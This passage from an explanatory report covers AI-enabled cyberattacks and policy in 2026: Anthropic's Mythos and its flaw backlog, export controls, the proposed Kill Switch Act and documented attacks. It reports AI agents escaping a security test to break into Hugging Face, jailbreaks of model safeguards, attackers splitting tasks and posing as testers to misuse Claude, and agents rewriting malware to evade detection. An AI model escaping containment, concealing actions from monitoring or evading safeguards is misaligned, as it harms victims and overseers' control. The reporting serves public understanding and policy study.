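Practitioners disagreed about how much had changed. Emanuel Salmona, co-founder of Nagomi Security, thought the change was fundamental. Security teams have usually had some time before an attacker finds a flaw, and more before the attacker can use it. Salmona told Nolan in April that AI was closing both gaps. For organisations that were already behind, he said, "The model they built their programs around stops working entirely."

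Spencer Whitman of the AI security company Gray Swan was struck by the automation, because Anthropic had reported that Mythos found flaws in large programs and tested the exploits by itself. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, thought smaller models might achieve similar results, but only for people with more technical skill and better tools. In his view, models like Mythos mattered largely because they could let less skilled people carry out sophisticated attacks.

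Others saw AI as speeding up a familiar threat. Kellman Meghu, chief technology officer of DeepCove Cybersecurity, told CSO that nothing in Anthropic's May progress report surprised him. His company had concluded almost two years earlier that AI greatly speeds up finding and exploiting flaws "in the hands of a competent researcher". The security technologist Bruce Schneier was harsher. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and wrote that it was simply untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

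Schneier's claim is about finding flaws, but Mythos had its clearest lead in writing exploits, as Cloudflare had noticed in early testing. People who sort reports of flaws could therefore reasonably have seen little new in Mythos, while those worried about how soon attackers can use those flaws had more reason for alarm.

Speeding up a known tactic can still change which attacks are worthwhile. A small company may have been safe mainly because breaking in would have cost more than the attacker could steal. If AI makes the same attack much cheaper, that protection disappears. In *Stop asking whether AI can run an entire attack*, DeBolt (2026) similarly urged security leaders to look for places where AI changes the cost, speed or scale of an intrusion. DeBolt is president of the threat intelligence company Intel 471, and his article was sponsored content. Most of the practitioners on either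 side also work for companies that sell security, and customers are likely to spend more if they believe their old defences no longer work.

### Why had developers fixed so few flaws?

Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within about a month, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Repairs were much slower. As of May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws, according to company figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

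Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, re-examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws about five months after the April launch. The table compares his figures, from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), with those for May. The May total of findings comes from SOFX's *Anthropic’s Glasswing Uncovers 10,000 Critical Software Flaws, Only 97 Fixed Upstream* (2026).

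| | May 2026 | About five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 2,545 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on Anthropic's dashboard |

About 10% of the findings had reached a maintainer, and the ledger listed fixes for under 1%. Anthropic's higher figure of 421 fixes would raise that share to 1.6%. Garrity couldn't reconcile the two counts and suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger with too little human review.

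The 26,153 findings behind the 1% figure are a different count from the 10,000 serious flaws. They include flaws of every severity, and many still needed checking to confirm they were real. Much of the backlog was at Anthropic, which had yet to report nine in ten of the findings to maintainers. Maintainers had fixed a higher but still low share of the flaws reported to them, between 8% and 17% depending on which count is right.

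The ledger also seems to omit fixes that Glasswing partners made to their own software. Mozilla alone made 271 fixes to Firefox, more than the ledger shows for all projects combined.

Anthropic wrote in the ledger that "independent human triage and review is the rate limiting step". Triage means deciding which reports are real and which are urgent. A reviewer has to establish whether the problem is a security flaw or just a bug, whether an attacker could reach that part of the program, and whether somebody has already reported it. The maintainers then have to write and test a patch that doesn't break anything else. One expert told CSO that many open-source projects that large companies depend on have only a few maintainers, often volunteers with other jobs.

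AI can help write patches, and a reader of Schneier's blog cited another blogger who asked why Anthropic didn't attach a patch to each report from the start. Doing so would save some work, but someone who knows the program would still have to check the patch.

Mistaken reports take up the same people's time. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the ledger listed as fixed, which made Garrity doubt its claim that 91.4% of its findings were real. But withdrawing a report is quicker than fixing a flaw, so withdrawals would probably outnumber fixes early on. Anthropic had withdrawn about 10% of the reports, close to the 9% error rate that its claim implies. That share could still rise, because maintainers hadn't finished with most of the rest.

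Delay also causes problems. Developers had already patched 18 of the flaws by the time Anthropic reported them, so some of the reviewers' work was wasted. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, raised the worse possibility that attackers would find the same flaws with other models. It reported that maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them by May. Repairs took two weeks on average, but that average can only include finished repairs, and the unfinished ones may well be harder.

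### Why did the severity ratings differ?

Garrity compared only findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%, so the maintainers must have given lower ratings to at least 44% of the findings Claude rated high or critical (the difference of 40.2 points, divided by 91.5).

Anthropic's contractors had agreed with the model's ratings far more often in April. Contractors can judge how bad a flaw looks in the code, but maintainers are more likely to know whether anyone uses that part of the program and what else protects it. Maintainers may also have reason to play down flaws in their own work. Garrity suspected Anthropic had given the model generic instructions for rating severity, but he couldn't check because the ledger doesn't show how the model reached each rating.

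Maintainers use severity to decide what to fix first, so a label that covers nine in ten reports gives a volunteer with limited time very little help.

### What did defenders change?

Large software companies released far more fixes. Microsoft's monthly updates corrected an average of 84 flaws each in the first quarter of 2026 and 966 in September, according to Brinqa, which sells tools for deciding which flaws to fix first. The total for the six months after the Glasswing announcement was 2,423. AI probably caused much of the increase, though the totals don't show who or what found each flaw.

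Customers then have to install all these fixes. Attackers were already exploiting only two of September's 966 flaws when Microsoft released the update, which supports the advice to patch exploited flaws first and the rest more slowly. But the experiment with GLM-5.3 and Firefox showed that the others aren't safe to ignore.

Security chiefs also began adding guardrails to restrict agents with too many privileges, Townsend (2026) reported in September in *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*. SecureAuth recommends that companies list every agent they run, give each one only the permissions its current task needs, and cut off any that behave oddly. Limiting permissions is an old security principle, and it doesn't depend on predicting how an attack will start. An agent that can only read a sales report can't delete the database, whether a criminal has misled it or it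 has made a mistake.

Such limits take work to maintain and can interfere with the tasks that made the agent useful. In the Bitdefender survey, 38% of respondents said the effort of maintaining security rules made it hard to reduce their exposure, and 35% feared disrupting operations.

Research by the threat intelligence company Flashpoint suggested in October that only 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI for their own defence, and many worried about the harm AI agents might do (Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*). The best evidence that AI-assisted review works is still Mozilla's surge of Firefox fixes in April, though a company without Mozilla's engineers shouldn't expect the same result.

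It is harder to tell whether all this prevented attacks. VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026 showed many more reported flaws than before, but no year-on-year growth in the number exploited, according to a podcast discussion with Garrity (Open Source Security, 2026). Defenders may have been keeping up, or attackers may not yet have had good enough models. The data end in June, before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

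By December, demand was growing for incident response, the work of containing an intrusion and repairing the damage. Jones (2026) reported in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* that researchers at Palo Alto Networks had warned that security teams would have to reorganise to handle the workload. Palo Alto Networks sells incident response, so it benefits if customers believe this.

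## What did Congress and governments do?

Financial regulators acted first. On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned bank chief executives to the Treasury at short notice. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Those summoned included the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend, but his bank was already a partner in Project Glasswing.

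Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources for most of its account, but Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

This meeting is the government action in 2026 most likely to have come directly from Anthropic's private warnings. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell inferred that it was "undoubtedly a reflection" of the company's talks with the government. "Undoubtedly" is too strong, because Fortune and Axios had both written about Mythos in late March, so Bessent and Powell could have been worried without a private briefing.

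Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the limited release as its own decision. If Hassett was right, the government had some say over the release of a frontier model two months before any official policy gave it that role. But he may have been taking credit for something Anthropic would have done anyway.

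Other countries held similar meetings. The Bank of Canada met major lenders on April 10, and the Bank of England planned to meet banks and insurers. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met banks and officials on April 23. The next day, Japan's Financial Services Agency hosted a meeting of officials and companies, who agreed to form a working group. Australia's banking regulator held several meetings with banks. These meetings all followed the public announcement, and there is no sign that Anthropic had privately warned these regulators beforehand.

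Banks probably got attention first because regulators already supervise them closely. US banks, for example, must hold some capital against the cost of cyberattacks.

Access to Mythos was uneven. UK AISI tested the model in April, but the European Commission confirmed an access agreement only on June 1, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Anthropic reportedly turned down a request for access from a member of a Chinese think tank. US officials suspected Beijing was behind it, which the Chinese embassy denied.

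### Which US agencies could use Mythos?

By the time the White House met Dario Amodei on April 17, parts of the US government wanted to use Mythos. CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, had perhaps the strongest claim to it. Anthropic had briefed the agency, but Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* cited two unnamed sources who said it could not use Mythos.

The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. CAISI was reportedly testing it. The Treasury was still negotiating for access. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials seeking access for civilian agencies.

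CISA was poorly equipped to use the model anyway. It had lost more than a third of its staff during Trump's second term, and he had proposed cutting up to $707 million more from its budget. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". After more than a year, the Senate still had not confirmed the nominee for permanent director. Axios could not establish whether these problems were why CISA lacked access.

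Several people also declined to discuss Mythos with reporters because of the lawsuit with Anthropic over the supply-chain label, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*. Jake Braun, a former White House deputy cyber director, said that meetings with executives were usually "a huge waste of time" unless officials then used them to make policy and checked that policy with the people who run the systems. CISA would normally do much of that work.

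### How did lawmakers respond?

After the classified briefings in April, Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said such meetings helped ensure "Congress is asking the right questions". Axios also reported that he was holding private roundtables with technology executives.

The separate demonstration of jailbroken models drew much stronger reactions. Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, called it "rather frightening" and said Congress was "light years behind". The demonstration was about shootings and bombings, so his alarm is little evidence of what OpenAI's and Anthropic's briefings achieved.

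In response to Mythos, a bipartisan group of 32 representatives wrote on May 13 to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that Cairncross leads, about revisiting federal cybersecurity policy. The letter could put pressure on the office but could not compel it to act.

The main bills came in the summer and autumn. None of them appears to have become law by early December.

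| Proposal | What it would do | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Make large AI companies able to shut down their models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown | Proposed in July |
| Audit bill from six House members of both parties | Require independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors that the Commerce Department accredits, and create a Commerce post to oversee AI security | Proposed in July |
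| Senator Mark Warner's testing proposal | Require companies to give their most powerful models to the NSA for testing before release | Proposed in July |
| Draft from Senate negotiators | Impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws | Talks had stalled by September 29 |

The two House bills became public within days of July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Warner had made his proposal shortly before the disclosure and then cited the break-in as a reason to adopt it. The published draft of the Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, so its sponsors, California Democrat Ted Lieu and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, had also begun work on it before the disclosure. Roll Call's *AI companies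 would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) mentions the break-in and the June export controls as background, but not the spring warnings.

### What would the Kill Switch Act do?

The bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system and offer it to others as a service. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. Each company would have to be able to stop its model, cut off users and suspend individual accounts. It would have 15 days to report a serious incident.

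The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists four kinds of incident that would allow the government to step in:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
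- a loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of CISA and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

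The bill mainly addresses models that act against their developers' wishes, while the spring warnings were mainly about people misusing models. The bill might still cover a very damaging attack by criminals, because the developer would not have intended that either. It would do little about downloaded models, since a company cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. All four kinds of incident exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in a security test when they escaped. The department could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents had left the controlled environment. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by stating this in the bill.

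Lieu said in August that he wanted Congress to pass the bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

### Why did the Senate talks stall?

In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. People who knew about the talks told Semafor that the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). By that account, the senators were responding mostly to a different danger from the one in the warnings about Mythos five months earlier.

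*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft, apparently from the same group, that contained the duty of care and the power to block models. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI, which matters because states were moving faster than Congress. California had just enacted two laws that provide for independent assessments of frontier models and a register of AI auditors, though their deadlines are in 2028 and 2029.

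Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump's opposition to regulation made agreement harder. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by September 29, it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

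A Republican objection then blocked Warner's AI safety bill. But the Senate passed his bill on cybersecurity in health care and sent it to the House, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Senators may find it easier to agree on protecting hospitals than on restricting AI companies.

Congress could still investigate. Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face break-in and asked for answers by October 1. House Democrats were also considering setting up a special committee on AI, with the power to compel testimony, if they won the chamber in November.

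### What did the June executive order change?

President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, but decided not to because he thought it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology figures had reportedly called him, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). He signed a narrower version on June 2.

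Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified test of their hacking ability. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to let the government examine these models early and help choose their first users.

News reports, including PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), generally said that the government would get up to a month with a model before its public release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) actually asks for access earlier, up to 30 days before a company gives the model to "other trusted partners". The difference would have mattered for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to partners but never released to the public.

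To address the backlog of unrepaired flaws, the order also directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days, where companies and officials could coordinate searches for vulnerabilities, confirm findings and prioritize patches. CISA was also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, in some cases including frontier models. This was a sensible answer to the complaint that Glasswing left out small defenders, but it gave CISA more work when it had far fewer staff than before.

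The order does not mention biological weapons, and the NSA's test covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". Sam Altman had described the dangers of both cyberattacks and biological weapons in April, but the order left the biological danger largely to existing voluntary tests and the unfinished bill on screening DNA orders.

The executive order's link to Mythos is fairly well documented. The law firm King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) notes that the order followed greater attention to the hacking abilities of frontier models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says more directly that Anthropic's development of Mythos triggered the order. Both accounts concern abilities that Anthropic had announced publicly, so they don't show how much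 the private warnings in March contributed.

CAISI was already testing frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements, when Trump issued his AI cybersecurity order. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered models for testing since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) overlooks this work when it calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in such testing. The order's newer elements were the NSA's authority to classify models and the government's role in choosing early users.

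The order cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and federal law as its legal basis. That authority is enough to instruct federal agencies, but it would be a weak basis for forcing companies to hand over their models. The order disclaims that aim, and its section on frontier models says that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

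### Why did the government restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. In the order, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

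Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the controls were apparently triggered when an American company told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and access their full hacking abilities, including finding zero-days and writing exploits. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other AI models shared them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

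The immediate cause was therefore a reported jailbreak in June rather than a warning in March, but the two are related. Fable 5 was essentially Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, so anyone who defeated them might get the abilities Anthropic had warned officials about.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the administration was using the law against a company it disliked, having feuded with Anthropic over military use of its models. The Commerce Department gave no reasons for its decision, which made this motive easier to suspect. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). But the government soon asked OpenAI to limit a model too, which suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation.

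### Is using a chatbot an export?

The order's legal basis was much weaker than its effect suggested. Commerce can require a licence to export sensitive technology. Its rules also treat releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

It is hard to call using Fable 5 a "release", because users get answers to their prompts but never see the model's weights or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which implies that the department did not already have it.

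The government's best reply is that if a foreign laboratory can copy part of a model by collecting enough of its answers, which is called distillation, then giving access is a little like handing over the technology. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak because the rule on deemed exports already excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

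The letter also relied on a rule about military and intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to every foreign national. Mayer Brown accepted that public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide ban on that basis.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Courts may never decide the question in that case, because Commerce soon eased and then lifted the restrictions. On June 26, it allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In its letter, Commerce noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for releasing such models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on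 Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Commerce lifted all the restrictions on June 30, after 18 days.

### Why did OpenAI limit GPT-5.6?

Two White House offices, Cairncross's and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked but did not order OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. This request may have been the second if Hassett's account of the Mythos release was right.

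Axios' unnamed source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. That connects the request to the danger Anthropic had described in the spring, but not to anything OpenAI had told officials then. The source also said OpenAI had been discussing the release with the administration since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

OpenAI began a limited preview on June 26 and launched the models widely on July 9, after the White House cleared them. The request therefore delayed the full release by about two weeks. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them.

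The available accounts cite no legal basis for the request. OpenAI was presumably free to refuse, but the government had just forced a competitor's newest models off the market.

### Is this a licensing system?

The White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, Daily and colleagues reported. The executive order rules out mandatory licensing, and Axios' source denied that the administration was "suddenly taking a heavier hand". By the administration's account, OpenAI agreed to a short delay for an unusually powerful model, and Commerce used an existing law to deal with one urgent problem.

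Critics on both the left and the right disagree. The conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 confirmed this. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes much the same case, pointing out that the administration decides what a model must do to pass, who may use it early and when the public can have it. After what happened to Anthropic, companies will find it hard to refuse.

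The critics were right about the 18 days in June when Anthropic needed a licence. Whether they were right about GPT-5.6 depends on whether OpenAI had a realistic choice. The best test would be a company that turned down such a request and released its model anyway, but none is known to have tried.

The critics' case is stronger because the administration has kept its voluntary framework secret. It reportedly finished the framework in early August and shared the outline with a few companies, but did not publish it. More than two dozen advocates from both sides of politics asked for its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it, according to LaCasse. In a hypothetical example from the Center for American Progress, unpublished rules let the government count the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and leave out its Democratic counterpart shortly before an election.

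Few of these critics think the government should have no power to stop a release. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, according to Transformer. So much of the dispute is about who sets the rules and whether anyone can appeal. The Kill Switch Act has gaps, but it would require a report to Congress after each shutdown order and give the company a way to go to court, neither of which followed automatically from Lutnick's letter.

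### What did the companies promise in September?

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general. The accord is voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

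These promises fit the summer's events better than they fit the spring warnings. The accord came after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, when politicians had become more worried about whether companies could control their own models. An auditor might also notice weak safeguards against criminals, depending on what the company asked the auditor to examine.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The administration's AI task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, agreed on some with the six companies in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

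| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

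Outsiders should be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to judge the quality of the audits because the companies have no deadline for completing them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, but in December the commitments were still voluntary.

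## Did the attacks that were warned of happen?

Anthropic's private warning was about 2026. By early December, attackers had used AI much more than in 2025, and several governments had reported break-ins by AI agents. But there had been no known "world-shaking" attack (the phrase is from Sam Altman's April interview) and no known case of anyone using AI to make a biological weapon.

### What exactly did the companies predict?

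According to an Axios column, Anthropic told officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026". The column gave no probability and did not define "large-scale". The term could mean attacks that reach hundreds of organisations or attacks that do enormous damage, and 2026 looks very different depending on which is meant.

Altman's forecasts to Axios are also hard to test. He said a world-shaking cyberattack was "totally possible", which could be true even if none happened. His expectation of "significant threats" from hacking by April 2027 is a slightly firmer prediction. He also said the danger of terrorists using AI to create novel pathogens was no longer theoretical, or soon wouldn't be, but he gave no date.

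Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already published a forecast to 2027 that is easier to check, because it specified the type of attack, whether attacks would rise or fall, the period and the agency's confidence. The agency said AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, which would increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes.

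### How much were attackers already using AI?

The best-documented earlier case is the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. The attackers chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences, then divided the attack into small jobs that each looked legitimate. In one example from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing an exploit, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

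AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, but Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Claude sometimes gave the attackers passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so they had to check its results.

Criminals were also using AI for narrower jobs. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the analysis covered 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3% of them had used AI to build attack tools such as malware.

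The warnings therefore came true only if AI-run attacks became more frequent or more severe in 2026. In late April, Google's Sandra Joyce said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet widespread (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*).

### What did attackers do between April and August?

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported new evidence of attackers using AI to find flaws and write exploits. For the first time, it had caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack, according to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. If Google did prevent it, an attack of roughly the kind Anthropic had predicted will be missing from any count of victims.

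Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the following months. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of them, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14. The activist used stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use an AI service, so other people paid for the AI use.

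Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same attackers copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the malware and rewrote it until they no longer did.

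Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical. It found no hacking that used Mythos or the closely related model Fable. The attackers used the weaker Claude models that were already on general sale.

AI-enabled attacks grew even though, as far as Anthropic could tell, attackers weren't using Mythos, the model it had warned about. Restricting Mythos may have prevented something worse, but older models were evidently dangerous enough for much of what happened. Attackers didn't usually need to find zero-days, one of the abilities that had made Mythos so alarming. Most relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and AI mainly increased how much of this work they could do.

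One important exception was a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that had Claude search for flaws in network equipment around the clock. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group tested its exploits on its own copies of the products and tried to break into government organisations that used the same kinds of equipment.

Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, but Google described a similar change elsewhere. CyberInsider reported that one criminal used a team of agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Google's researchers thought by September that it was safe to assume all attackers used AI to some extent. If they were right, "AI-enabled" no longer distinguishes one attack from another, and how much of the work AI did is a more useful question.

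### What changed in the autumn?

In October, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) described hackers as turning into "AI agent babysitters". On November 16, Google reported what it believed was the first attack that AI had run from start to finish. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), the hackers had built a system that compares widely used software before and after a patch, works out what the patch fixed, writes an exploit and uses it. Researchers had already shown with Firefox that a downloadable model could turn patches into exploits, and now criminals were doing it with no person involved in the intrusion.

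The victims appear to have been French media, entertainment and education websites, which are unlikely targets for a major attack. The system was also easy to notice because its designers had chosen speed over stealth.

Government reports followed in the last full week of November. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents, four of which succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Two of the four hit operators of critical infrastructure, but the Swiss authorities reported no major disruption. Italy described agents breaking into many systems within a few hours. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September, some of which took online services down.

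The British attacks exploited old weaknesses, such as passwords left in published code. The attacks began in September, soon after the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, but the timing alone doesn't show which models the attackers used.

Attackers could also get ready-made tools such as CyberStrikeAI, which directs 44 AI agents. The security company TrendAI found it in use against Japanese targets (The Hacker News, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, 2026). Microsoft later linked it to a break-in at an internet provider, in which the intruder planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026). India's national cyber response team warned that AI-assisted attackers were triggering unauthorised payments (The Hacker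 News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026).

The evidence that AI was involved is much stronger for some of these events than for others.

| Event in 2026 | Evidence of AI's role | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Activist, ShinyHunters and Russian cases | Direct: Anthropic saw the activity on its own service | Large thefts of data |
| Attacks on French websites | Strong: Google found the attackers' system | Break-ins; scale unclear |
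| Five Swiss attacks | Official confirmation, without naming the tools used | Four break-ins, no major disruption |
| Internet provider | Microsoft linked the attack to a known AI tool | Access to subscriber records |
| Indian payments | Official warning | Unauthorised payments |
| Zero-day exploit found in May | Google's inference | Possibly none |
| Rise in exploited zero-days in August | Suspicion only | Unknown |

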